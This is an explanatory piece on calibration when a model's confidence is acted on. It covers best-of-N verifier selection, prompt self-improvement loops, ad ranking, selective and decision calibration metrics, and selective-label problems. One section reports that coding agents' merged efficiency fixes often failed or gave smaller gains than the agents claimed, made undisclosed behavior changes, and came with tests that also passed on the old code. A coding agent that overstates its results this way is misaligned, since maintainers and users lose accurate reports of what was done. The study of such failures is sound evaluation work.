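|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 72.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 66.9% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 65.1% | 80% |

Half of the answers the system uses have a medium score, whether it writes one candidate or eight. If the high and low scores are calibrated too, going from one candidate to eight moves the signed gap over all chosen answers from zero to about −7.4 points. This change is all residual shift, because the chosen medium-score answers are right less often than medium-score answers in general.

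Someone who looked at all eight scores could estimate much more accurately whether an answer with a medium score is right. If any of the scores were high, the question would be easy, and the answer would have a 95% chance of being right. If any were low, the question would be hard, and the chance would be 65%. The 80% figure would still be correct only if all eight scores were medium.

Zhuang and colleagues, whose tests of models that reason only when unsure appeared earlier, prove a general version of this result. They write $\theta$ for how easy a question is, $h(\theta)$ for how common questions of that easiness are, $f(s \mid \theta)$ for the density of scores on them, and $F(s \mid \theta)$ for the share of scores at or below $s$. They assume that the candidates are independent once the question's easiness is fixed and that no two scores tie. Two further conditions connect scores and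 easiness:

- among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are right at least as often;
- answers to easier questions tend to score higher, so $F(s \mid \theta)$ does not rise with $\theta$.

Under these conditions, the accuracy of chosen answers at any fixed score can only fall or stay the same as the number of candidates grows. The proof follows the mix of questions behind a winning score of $s$. An answer with that score wins only if the other $N-1$ answers score lower, so questions of easiness $\theta$ have a weight proportional to

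$$h(\theta)\, f(s \mid \theta)\, F(s \mid \theta)^{N-1}.$$

Each extra candidate multiplies the weight by $F(s \mid \theta)$, which is smaller for easier questions, so the mix shifts towards harder ones. A verifier that was calibrated on single answers will be overconfident on the chosen ones or, at best, still calibrated.

The second condition can fail on trick questions, where wrong answers look convincing and get high scores. A medium best score would then be a sign that the question is not a trick, and accuracy at that score could rise with more candidates.

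### Measurements on verifiers

Zhuang and colleagues tested nine verifiers, including their own StartLux-Decision models and four chat models, on school-level arithmetic and other reasoning problems. Their nine-billion-parameter verifier was underconfident on single answers in the 80–90% band, where 92% were right. When it chose the highest-scoring of 32 answers, only 78% of its choices in that band were right. Assuming an average confidence of 85%, the middle of the band, the signed gap (accuracy minus confidence) moved from about +7 points to about −7.

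One band of one verifier isn't much evidence, but the other results are consistent with it. With 16 candidates, scores calibrated on single answers were overconfident for the chosen answers in 111 of 113 pairings of a verifier with a model that wrote the candidates. The gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. On datasets not used for calibration, signed gaps ranged from −0.8 to −14.6 points with 2 to 32 candidates. Any error limit that a user sets from single answers may therefore fail on chosen ones.

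Zhuang and colleagues also examined the role of difficulty directly. They took answers that the same verifier had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and grouped them by its average score for the other answers to the question. Accuracy was 75.6% in the group with the lowest averages, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% in the highest. The average score is only a proxy for how easy the question is, so this supports the first condition but doesn't prove it. It does show that the other scores contain a lot of information that isn't in the winning score.

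If so, a verifier that reads all the candidates together should be better calibrated on the one it scores highest. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built one that reads the internal states a language model produced while writing each answer. They compared it with a simpler network that reads one answer at a time, and with a version of their verifier restricted to one answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the answers to competition mathematics problems.

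| Verifier, on the MATH problems | Accuracy, best of 4 | Accuracy, best of 64 | Change in Brier score of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, one answer at a time | 72.0% | 74.3% | 27% worse |
| Kim and colleagues' design, one answer at a time | 71.6% | 72.5% | 33% worse |
| Kim and colleagues' design, all answers together | 72.2% | 76.1% | 1% better |

With the two verifiers that saw one answer at a time, adding candidates made the chosen answers slightly better but their scores much less reliable. The last two rows suggest that seeing the other answers made the difference, because the design was otherwise the same. The joint verifier was still not well calibrated. Its ECE on best-of-64 answers was between 7.5 and 17.3 points across five sets of problems, and on two of the other sets its Brier score got 15% to 18% worse between 4 and 64 candidates.

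### Choosing between versions of a system

The winner's curse also affects developers who try several versions of a system on a small test and keep the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The loop scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 separate questions.

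After up to 20 rounds, the loop's own score exceeded the accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Much of the difference comes from the larger random error in scores on fewer questions. If a version's true accuracy is 75%, its score has a standard deviation of about 11 points on 16 questions and 2.7 points on 256. The loop also reuses the same questions in every round, so a version whose score was inflated by chance keeps that score.

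Keeping a version only if it scores better can produce a winner's curse even with a single candidate. In an example from Hu and Tang, a new version is truly worse than the current one by one standard deviation of the measurement error. It is accepted only if its error is larger than that, so the average error among accepted versions is 1.53 standard deviations. A threshold on a calibrated score doesn't cause a winner's curse (see the previous section), but the measured gain here is only unbiased, not calibrated, because a version that seems slightly better is often worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements in the settings Hu and Tang examined.

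Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program that improves a system's instructions by trial and error. With 16 questions for selection, its scores implied these gains over the starting instructions:

| Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
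| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set did not increase GEPA's real gain, partly because scoring each version used more of the budget, so GEPA could try fewer versions. In the rewriting loops on TREC, by contrast, the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the larger set. An inflated score doesn't show whether the loop kept a bad version, because overestimation is distinct from regret.

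### Ranking ads

Advertising systems often score a large pool of ads and show only the top few. The predictions for the ads shown therefore tend to be too high, and *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) calls this maximization bias. In its example, there are two ads, and users click on each half of the time. The model predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each ad, independently and with equal probability. The system shows the ad with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 three times in four, so the average prediction for the ad shown is 0.55, while its true click rate is 0.5.

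The predictions in this example are unbiased for each ad but not calibrated, because users click on only half of the ads with a prediction of 0.6. Recalibrating on single ads would replace both 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.5 and remove the bias that comes from choosing the highest-scoring ad.

The results were less clear on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. Fan and colleagues selected the ads with the highest predicted click rates, and predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by 3.2% for the top 2% of ads and by 3.9% for the top 10%. Four standard recalibration methods left an excess of 1.6% to 2.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining excess to maximization bias and propose a correction based on how much predictions vary between retrained models.

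That explanation is incomplete, because taking the top 2% by score can't create a gap if the score is calibrated on the ads being ranked. Fan and colleagues recalibrated on ads like those in the training data, then tested on a deliberately altered mix in which users clicked on 20.1% of ads instead of about 25%. Some of the remaining error could come from that change.

### Accurate models that promise illusory gains

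Errors that don't come from random noise can also mislead someone who acts on the highest prediction. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher tries doses spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits a straight line through zero. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6 points. But its highest prediction is at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the actual benefit is 0.

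This is a worked version of an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026). The large errors affect only 1% of the doses, so they barely change an overall measure of accuracy, but the search for the best dose picks one of those doses. Sample splitting, which here means choosing the dose with one half of the data and checking the prediction with a model fitted to the other half, wouldn't help. It removes only errors that differ between samples, and both halves give almost the same line. Bastani and colleagues show that regularization, which holds a model's estimates back to prevent overfitting, can cause the same problem even when the right type of model is used.

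Bastani and colleagues then tested a realistic case, the placement of refugees in 43 US locations. A model predicts each person's chance of finding work in each location, and an algorithm assigns people to maximize the predicted total. In the simulated data, no assignment could beat a random one, because a given location changed everyone's chance of finding work by the same amount. Models that met the usual standards of accuracy, stability and calibration still predicted that the optimized assignment would raise employment by around 60%. Published studies of real placements use the same kind of calculation to report gains of 22% to 75%.

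In a sample of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from optimized decisions, 53 relied on a model to predict the outcomes of decisions nobody had made. Of those, 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions, and seven offered calibration as a reason to trust the result. The simulation shows that this calculation would produce gains whether or not they were real, but it doesn't show that the gains in any of these papers are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique with two groups that had proposed refugee matching, one group produced new estimates that did not depend on predicted outcomes and did establish gains.

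## Choosing a measure for the acted-on cases

The same set of answers can call for different measures depending on how it is used. If a program forwards every answer above a confidence threshold, the forwarded set is acceptable as long as few of the answers are wrong, whatever confidence the model gave them. A doctor who reads the probability next to each answer needs that probability to be about right, even if the answers are usually correct.

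### Measures on the accepted answers alone

Selective calibration holds if, among the accepted answers with a stated confidence of 0.80, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. *Calibrated Selective Classification* measures departures from it with the selective calibration error:

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\bigl|\Pr(Y=1 \mid S, A=1) - S\bigr|^{q} \;\big|\; A=1\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

As before, $S$ is the stated confidence, $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and $A$ is 1 if someone acts on it. With $q=1$, the formula gives the ECE of the answers acted on, or selective ECE. A higher $q$ gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, and with $q=\infty$ only the largest gap counts.

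In the example with 1,000 answers, the user accepted 150 answers at 0.90 and 50 at 0.98, and 80% of each group were right. The selective ECE is therefore 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12 points.

| Measure | All 1,000 answers | The 200 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 36% | 20% |
| Signed gap | −2.4 points | −12 points |
| ECE ($q=1$) | 2.4 points | 12 points |
| Root-mean-square gap ($q=2$) | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |
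| Gap at the worst level ($q=\infty$) | 18 points | 18 points |
| Brier score | 0.227 | 0.176 |

The accepted answers were more accurate than the full set, but their confidence was less reliable. The Brier score still improved because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good Brier score on the accepted answers can hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

The ECE figures in the table are exact because the model uses only three levels of confidence. With more levels, the result depends on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme case in which half of the answers have a confidence just below 0.5 and are all wrong, and the other half have a confidence just above 0.5 and are all right. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both halves fall into the middle bin and the ECE is zero. With an even number, a bin edge separates them and the ECE is almost 50 points.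 Anyone who reports a selective ECE should therefore also report the bins and put one of the edges at the acceptance threshold.

### How the measures change with the threshold

A user who hasn't yet settled on a threshold can calculate the measures for each candidate.

| Accept answers at or above | Coverage | Selective error | Selective ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 36% | 2.4 points |
| 0.90 | 20% | 20% | 12 points |
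| 0.98 | 5% | 20% | 18 points |

The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective error against coverage, is the standard way to compare systems that can abstain. The calibration-coverage curve plots selective calibration error instead. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers the error but worsens the calibration, and raising it again to 0.98 worsens the calibration further without lowering the error. Other models behave differently, and according to *Calibrated Selective Classification*, more confident predictions are often, but not always, better calibrated too.

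Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it. This area is convenient for ranking models, but it averages over many thresholds that a given user will never apply. Someone who accepts 20% of the answers needs the height of the curve at 20%, where a model with a smaller area can still be worse.

### Why one measure can look good while another looks bad

Suppose a program accepts 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 0.80, and 990 of them are right. Selective error is 1%, which is excellent for most purposes, but the signed gap is +19 percentage points. This underconfidence doesn't hurt the program's users, but it does hurt people who need 90% accuracy to break even, because they see 0.80 and abstain. If a right answer earns them 1 point and a wrong one loses them 9, they miss out on 990 − 90 = 900 points. A measure computed only on the answers they accept leaves out this loss,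 because they accepted none of these 1,000.

An accurate probability may also matter more than low error. *Calibrated Selective Classification* gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A model that predicts no cancer will probably be right, and a selection rule designed for accuracy would accept the prediction. But a doctor might plan care quite differently at a risk of 30% than at 3%, so selective calibration error is the relevant measure for that doctor.

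A signed gap of zero can be misleading in another way. Suppose a user accepts 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | −10 points |
| 0.88 | 100 | 98 | +10 points |

The stated confidence implies 168 right answers, and 168 are right, so the signed gap over the accepted answers is zero, but the selective ECE is 10 points. These calibration errors don't matter to a user who treats all 200 answers alike, because the total number right is what they expected. They do matter to a user who stakes more money on the answers at 0.88 than on those at 0.80, because that user's return will differ from what the stated confidence implies.

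### Decision calibration

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that errors in a prediction matter only if they could affect what someone does or how well it turns out. They call a model decision calibrated for a user if the loss the user would calculate from the predictions equals, on average, the loss the user actually incurs. This must hold for each way of choosing actions under consideration.

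Later papers use a slightly stronger version that is easier to check. Write $a(S)$ for the action that looks best if the stated confidence is correct. The model is decision calibrated if, for every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - S)\,\mathbf{1}\{a(S) = a\}\bigr] = 0,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, the signed gap has to be zero within each group of cases that leads to the same action. If the only actions are accepting and abstaining, there are just two gaps to check. The model with 1,000 answers passes for the 800 answers at 0.60, where the gap is zero, and fails for the 200 accepted answers, where it is −12 points. The 200 answers in the last table pass, as long as the user does the same thing with all of them.

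Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration guarantees that a user's expected loss is correct and that the user could not have done better with a different rule from the set under consideration. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the corresponding guarantees of full calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". The user in the first section who needed 85% accuracy had neither guarantee. They expected a gain but made a loss, which they could have avoided by always abstaining.

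Ordinary calibration is a special case of this idea. Zhao and colleagues show that a model is calibrated at every level of confidence exactly when it is decision calibrated for every possible choice between answering and abstaining. If the confidence is right on average above every threshold, it is also right on average between any two thresholds, and bringing those two together leaves a single level of confidence. A user has only one threshold, so they need much less than calibration at every level.

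Decision calibration reduces the number of checks most when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a model gives a probability for each of ten skin diseases, rounded to the nearest 10 points. It could state 92,378 sets of probabilities, and full calibration requires each set to match the true frequencies. A clinic that chooses among three treatments only needs the ten probabilities to be right on average within each group of patients recommended the same treatment, so it has 30 averages to check. The clinic still has no guarantee about an individual patient. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, point out that two decision-calibrated models can recommend different treatments for many of the same people.

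Du and colleagues also show that a model's Brier score can improve while decisions based on its predictions get worse. In their example, a hospital has two models of almost equal accuracy and treats patients whose predicted chance of illness is above 50%. An existing procedure for making the models' predictions agree improves both Brier scores, but it also raises the prediction above 50% for a patient who should not be treated.

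### Why it makes sense to trust a decision-calibrated model

A user of a decision-calibrated model could still worry about errors that cancel out across the cases where they take the same action. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) therefore consider a user who knows nothing about the model's errors except which calibration conditions it meets, and who wants the rule with the best worst case (the minimax rule). They prove that if the model is decision calibrated, this rule is to act as if the stated probabilities were true.

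Suppose an opponent sets the true frequency at each confidence level to hurt the user as much as possible, but must keep the model decision calibrated. Let $V$ be the average payoff expected by a user who trusts the model.

- The trusting user gets $V$ whatever the opponent does. Within each action, the payoff depends only on the average outcome, and decision calibration fixes that average.
- Against any other rule, the opponent can make every stated probability exactly true. Acting on true probabilities is optimal, so the other rule earns at most $V$.

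No rule therefore has a better worst case than trusting the model.

Suppose the user breaks even at 75%, so that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Accepting all 200 answers earns 168 − 3 × 32 = 72 points, as expected. Accepting only the answers at 0.88 would earn 98 − 3 × 2 = 92 points, but a user who knows only that the gaps cancel can't tell that this rule is better. If the errors were reversed, with 90 right answers at 0.80 and 78 at 0.88, accepting everything would still earn 72 points, while accepting only the answers at 0.88 would earn 12. The user would need to measure the gap at each level to choose between the two rules.

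A cautious user's best rule depends on the guarantee. If the model's confidence is known only to be right on average within each bin, the user should act on the bin's average confidence. For example, if a bin runs from 0.80 to 0.90 with an average of 0.84, a user who breaks even at 85% should abstain on the whole bin, including answers at 0.89. With no guarantee, a cautious user should ignore the model. Once the model is decision calibrated, further guarantees don't change the minimax rule.

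Kiyani and colleagues also measured how much a user loses by being cautious when a model is not decision calibrated. They trained one model to predict demand for shared bicycles and another to predict house prices, and a simulated user of each model chose among three levels of staffing or investment. The models met only a weak condition, that their errors were uncorrelated with their predictions.

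| Data | Test conditions | Payoff from trusting the model | Payoff from the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles | Worst case for the trusting user | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| House prices | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| House prices | Worst case for the trusting user | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious rule lost 2% to 4% in ordinary conditions and gained 5% to 7% in the worst case. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often conditions like the worst case occur. The results don't show this, because Kiyani and colleagues constructed the worst case deliberately.

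The theorem assumes that payoffs are linear in the outcome. This holds for answers that are either right or wrong, because a payoff with only two possible values is always linear in the probability. It can fail when the model predicts a quantity. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investors for whom doubling a loss makes it more than twice as bad. Even a correct prediction of the average return isn't enough for them.

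### Calibration decision loss

A developer who supplies a model to many people can't check decision calibration for each of them without knowing their decisions. Calibration decision loss covers all of them with a single worst-case number. For one decision, it compares the average payoff from trusting the stated confidence with the average payoff after recalibration, in which the true frequency replaces each stated figure. The calibration decision loss is the largest such difference over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1:

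$$\text{CDL} = \sup_{\text{decisions}} \bigl(\text{payoff after recalibration} - \text{payoff from trusting the model}\bigr).$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and abstaining scores 0.9. Given 1,000 answers, a user who trusts the model's confidence accepts the 200 at 0.90 or above, which score 160 in total, and abstains on the rest for another 720, making 880. After recalibration, the user would abstain on everything and score 900, a gain of 20 points, or 0.020 per answer. The calibration decision loss, which is the loss for the worst possible decision problem, is only slightly higher at 0.022. In that problem, the score for abstaining depends on whether the answer would have been right.

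Like ECE, this figure is an average over all cases. All 20 points come from the 200 accepted answers, so the loss per accepted answer is 0.10, five times the overall average.

The two measures are related but can be far apart. Gopalan and Hu give the bounds

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

and an example close to each limit. Take a model that always states 50% for an event that happens 55% of the time. Someone who has to guess whether the event will happen, and guesses no at 50%, is right 45% of the time. Always guessing yes would make them right 55% of the time. An ECE of 5 points has cost them 10 points. Now take a model whose stated probabilities are spread evenly over almost the whole range and are all 5 points too high. The ECE is again 5 points, but the error changes a user's action only if their break-even point lies between the stated and the true probability. That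 happens in about one case in 20, and the calibration decision loss is below 0.3 points.

The same ECE is therefore much more harmful to someone who acts on a threshold if many answers have a confidence just above it. Language models that give most of their answers a confidence of 0.90 or 0.95 are closer to the first example than to the second.

Gopalan and colleagues show that if the confidence can take any value, no finite number of labelled cases is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss in general. They make it measurable by considering only recalibrations with a simple structure, such as those that keep the answers in the same order. This leaves out few realistic users. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) note in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

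Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure for people who act on thresholds, the cutoff calibration error:

$$\sup_{\text{intervals } I}\; \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - S)\,\mathbf{1}\{S \in I\}\bigr]\bigr|.$$

This measure is never larger than the ECE, and unlike the ECE it needs no bins. As with the ECE, dividing it by coverage gives a limit on the signed gap above any threshold, so a developer can publish one number and each user can divide it by the coverage at their own threshold. For the model with 1,000 answers, the worst interval starts at 0.90 and the error is 2.4 points, the same as the ECE.

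Researchers have not yet settled on a general-purpose measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) each propose another that people can estimate from data and rely on for decisions.

### When the selection uses other information

All the guarantees so far assume that the user's action depends only on the model's prediction, a limit that Zhao and colleagues state. The email assistant from the second section shows why this matters. Its model was calibrated at 0.80 and the threshold was 0.75, so the prediction led to the same action, sending the reply, in all 1,000 cases, and the model is therefore decision calibrated. But a stored page answered the common questions first, and the replies that customers received had a signed gap of −20 points.

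People select in the same way. Suppose a model recommends a treatment for 100 patients, giving each a 70% chance of benefiting, and 70 would benefit. A doctor has also examined the patients.

| Doctor's own view | Patients | Would benefit | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 54 (90%) | +20 points |
| Don't treat | 40 | 16 (40%) | −30 points |

The model is decision calibrated, but its figure is wrong both for patients where the doctor agrees with it and for patients where the doctor disagrees. If the doctor treats only when both recommend treatment, the acted-on cases are those in the first row.

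*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to this situation. Two parties hold different information about the same case. For example, a model might have learned from a huge number of records, while a doctor has noticed the patient's mood or smell. The parties take turns recommending an action, and each can revise its prediction after receiving the other's recommendation. The extended condition requires the signed gap to be zero for every pairing of the action that a party's own prediction leads to with the action that the other party has just recommended. To meet this condition in the example, the model would first have to take the doctor's view into account. It could then state 90% for the 60 patients and 40% for the other 40 patients, whom it might no longer recommend treating.

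Collina and colleagues prove that two parties who meet this condition and a related one can reach decisions about as good as those of the best rule in a certain class of rules that use both parties' information. The result requires that whenever the combined information helps, at least one party's own information helps a little. This requirement fails when two people each see one coin toss and predict whether the coins match. Each person says 50%, so they agree, and both are calibrated given what the other has said, but their combined information determines the answer.

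The doctor's recommendation also leaves out some of what the doctor knows. A doctor who recommends treatment for two patients may be sure about one and doubtful about the other, and may later follow the model's advice for only one of them. Calibration for each combination of the doctor's and the model's recommendations therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on the cases where the doctor follows the advice.

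Multicalibration is more general. It requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\ \text{case in } g) = s \quad \text{for every confidence } s \text{ and every group } g.$$

Researchers developed multicalibration partly out of concern for fairness. As Gopalan and Hu explain, a model that predicts disease can be calibrated over all patients but badly miscalibrated for those with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. The groups don't have to be groups of people, and if one of them is the acted-on set, multicalibration includes selective calibration. Du and colleagues write decision calibration in a similar form, with one group for each action that the prediction leads to, but they only require the predictions in each group to be right on average.

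For the email assistant, the natural groups are common and rare questions. A model calibrated within both groups would have a confidence of about 0.93 on the common questions and 0.60 on the rare ones. The stored page would still remove the common questions, but the remaining replies would have a confidence of 0.60, below the threshold of 0.75, so the assistant would stop sending them.

This works because the assistant can detect whether a question is common before it outputs a confidence. When a person selects cases using information the model never receives, the model can't adjust for that selection in advance. Someone can still measure the gap afterwards on the cases the person acted on, or ask for the person's opinion first and give it to the model as another input. Each added group also needs enough labelled cases of its own.

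### Which measure to report

| Use | What to report |
|---|---|
| A program treats all accepted answers alike | Selective error and coverage, plus the signed gap if anyone budgets for the number of errors |
| A person reads the confidence of each accepted answer, or stakes more on higher figures | Selective calibration error, with the gap at each level |
| A user is still choosing a threshold | Risk-coverage and calibration-coverage curves |
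| The confidence determines which of several actions to take | The signed gap within each action, including abstaining |
| Many users have thresholds that the developer doesn't know | Cutoff calibration error, which each user divides by their own coverage |
| Users face many different decisions, and the model uses only a few levels of confidence | Calibration decision loss |
| A filter with its own information removes some cases | Selective error and selective calibration error on the cases that remain, and calibration within the groups that the filter uses |
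| A person and a model both recommend an action | The signed gap for each pair of recommendations, and separately for the cases in which the person followed the model |

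## Getting outcomes for the acted-on cases

Every measure in the previous section compares stated confidence with outcomes, so using them requires knowing the outcomes. This is easy with an answer key, but in most working systems the outcomes come from everyday records, such as those of loan repayments, patient readmissions or accepted code changes. These records can be misleading even when every entry is correct.

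### Outcomes that exist only where someone acted

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 loan applicants an 80% chance of repaying. A loan officer interviews them all and approves 400, of whom 360 repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is therefore 90% at a stated confidence of 80%, a signed gap of +10 points. The lender doesn't know whether the other 600 would have repaid, because they received no loans.

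The +10 points are correct for the loans the officer approved, but the figure can mislead the lender if it is used for anything else. If 440 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the model was calibrated over all 1,000 applicants. In that case, a lender that raised the model's figure to 90% and dropped the interviews would find that only 80% repaid. The records alone are consistent with an overall repayment rate anywhere from 36%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 96%, if all of them would have.

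This is the selective labels problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates with bail. A judge finds out whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) when they compared an algorithm with judges, because their data came from earlier judges' decisions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe an older version in medicine, called verification bias, in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). A test result can affect whether a patient gets the biopsy that would show if the test was right.

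A program that forwards only a model's answers above a threshold is missing the outcomes of the answers it holds back. Its records can be used to evaluate a stricter threshold, because every answer that would pass was already forwarded, but not a looser one.

### When acting changes the outcome

People often act on a forecast in order to change the outcome, whereas using an answer to a factual question doesn't change whether it is right. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 40% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, and 80 of them would return without extra care. The hospital arranges follow-up appointments for all 200, and only 50 return. The model was right about what would have happened without the appointments, so the signed gap of −15 points measures how much they helped.

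Good calibration after deployment can mean that acting on a model's predictions didn't change outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) considers two groups of patients in a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only the group whose prediction is above a threshold. If the model is calibrated before and after this change, its prediction for each group equals both the old and the new outcome rate. The two rates are then the same, so any change in treatment had no effect. The result doesn't extend directly to models with more groups, because benefits to some patients could cancel harm to others with the same prediction.

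Good ranking performance can mislead too. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a cancer centre used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and now gives it only to those a model predicts will survive longer. The patients still treated have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner than they would have with it. Their early deaths match the model's predictions, so its AUROC stays high.

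In real data, it can be hard to tell whether treatment caused a gap between predicted and observed risk. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that overestimated the risk of heart and metabolic disease in an Australian study. Its training data came from 1989 to 2005, and by the time of the study more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs. But the study also defined cardiovascular disease differently, which could explain some of the gap. Swaminathan and colleagues recommend looking for the cause of a gap before correcting it. The right correction depends on whether users need the risk with treatment or without it.

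### Approval is not correctness

Software projects record whether a maintainer merged a proposed change, which means accepting it into the code, but a merged change may still be incorrect. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested merged changes that coding agents had proposed to make software more efficient. For each of 30 fixes, they rebuilt the code from before and after the change and ran both versions 12 times at each of three workload sizes. A fix passed if it cut resource use by at least 5% on the largest workload, the difference was statistically significant, and the gain matched any figure the agent had claimed.

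Eighteen of the 30 fixes passed, and three helped less than the agent had claimed. Of the other nine, six fell short of a 5% gain and three were slower than the original code. If the agent had attached a confidence of 0.90 to each of the 30 fixes, counting merges as successes would have given a signed gap of +10 points, while counting only the fixes that passed would have given −30.

The true failure rate is uncertain. Nine failures in 30 fixes would give a 95% interval of 17% to 48% even if the sample were random, and it wasn't, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could easily rebuild and measure. Such fixes tend to be small, and small gains disappear most easily, so the sample may overstate the failure rate. The fixes date from October 2025 or earlier.

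Other results suggest why a merge is weak evidence. In a larger set of 1,105 fixes, maintainers accepted 33% in the projects that had merged other agents' changes least often and 84% in those that had merged them most often. Qi and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the tests or measurements that came with a fix. One project owner took four minutes to merge a fix that was meant to store a sound recording's frequency data so the program wouldn't have to recalculate it. The program still recalculated the data every time because the new code never set the value it checked to see whether the data had been stored.

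Automated tests were not much better as a substitute. The agent's tests also passed on the old code for 17 of the 28 merged fixes where they ran on it, so they could not show that those fixes had worked. Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the code's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention, on inputs the tests didn't cover.

A rejection doesn't prove that a fix was bad either. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes that came with a measurement, and the claimed gain held up in six. They selected these fixes by different criteria from the accepted ones and used a looser test, so comparing the two groups can't show whether maintainers recognise good fixes.

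### Labels and audits

The most direct remedy is to collect labels that don't depend on the action, such as the re-runs by Qi and colleagues or Microsoft's relevance labels for ads that never reached the auction. This assumes that the label measures what users care about, but a relevant ad may still produce no sales. It also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the labeller. When Qi and colleagues classified the fixes, they could see which ones maintainers had merged, a weakness they acknowledge. Auditors therefore shouldn't see the model's confidence or what anyone did with its answer.

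Labelling every case usually takes too much work, so a team can audit a random sample of the acted-on cases. Complaints and flagged cases can't replace the sample, because they are not typical of the rest. The team should also audit some rejected cases to learn what the selection rule misses. Qi and colleagues had language models screen candidate fixes, then checked every tenth one of the 6,047 that the models rejected and confirmed those rejections. When an audit of $n$ random cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. For 604 cases, that is 0.5%, or about 30 of the 6,047.

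An audit works only if the auditor can still find out the right answer. An auditor can read an unsent draft email and judge it, but usually can't find out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that was never made.

### Acting at random

The lender could approve a random 60 of the 600 rejected applicants. If 44 repay, the estimated repayment rate is 73% for all 600 and 80% for all 1,000 applicants, with the latter accurate to within about 7 points. The lender would lose money on the 16 bad loans. This method assumes that the officer doesn't influence which applicants get the extra loans and that the lender treats those borrowers like any others. It also requires someone to accept the bad outcomes, which may be impossible when the decision is whether to release a defendant.

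If follow-up changes the outcome, the hospital would have to withhold it from some randomly chosen high-risk patients to learn their risk without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomize doctors or clinics, giving only some of them access to the model and comparing how their patients fare. This shows whether using the model helps patients, but it doesn't directly test whether the model's probabilities are right. Comparing patients before and after deployment is less reliable because other aspects of care may also have changed.

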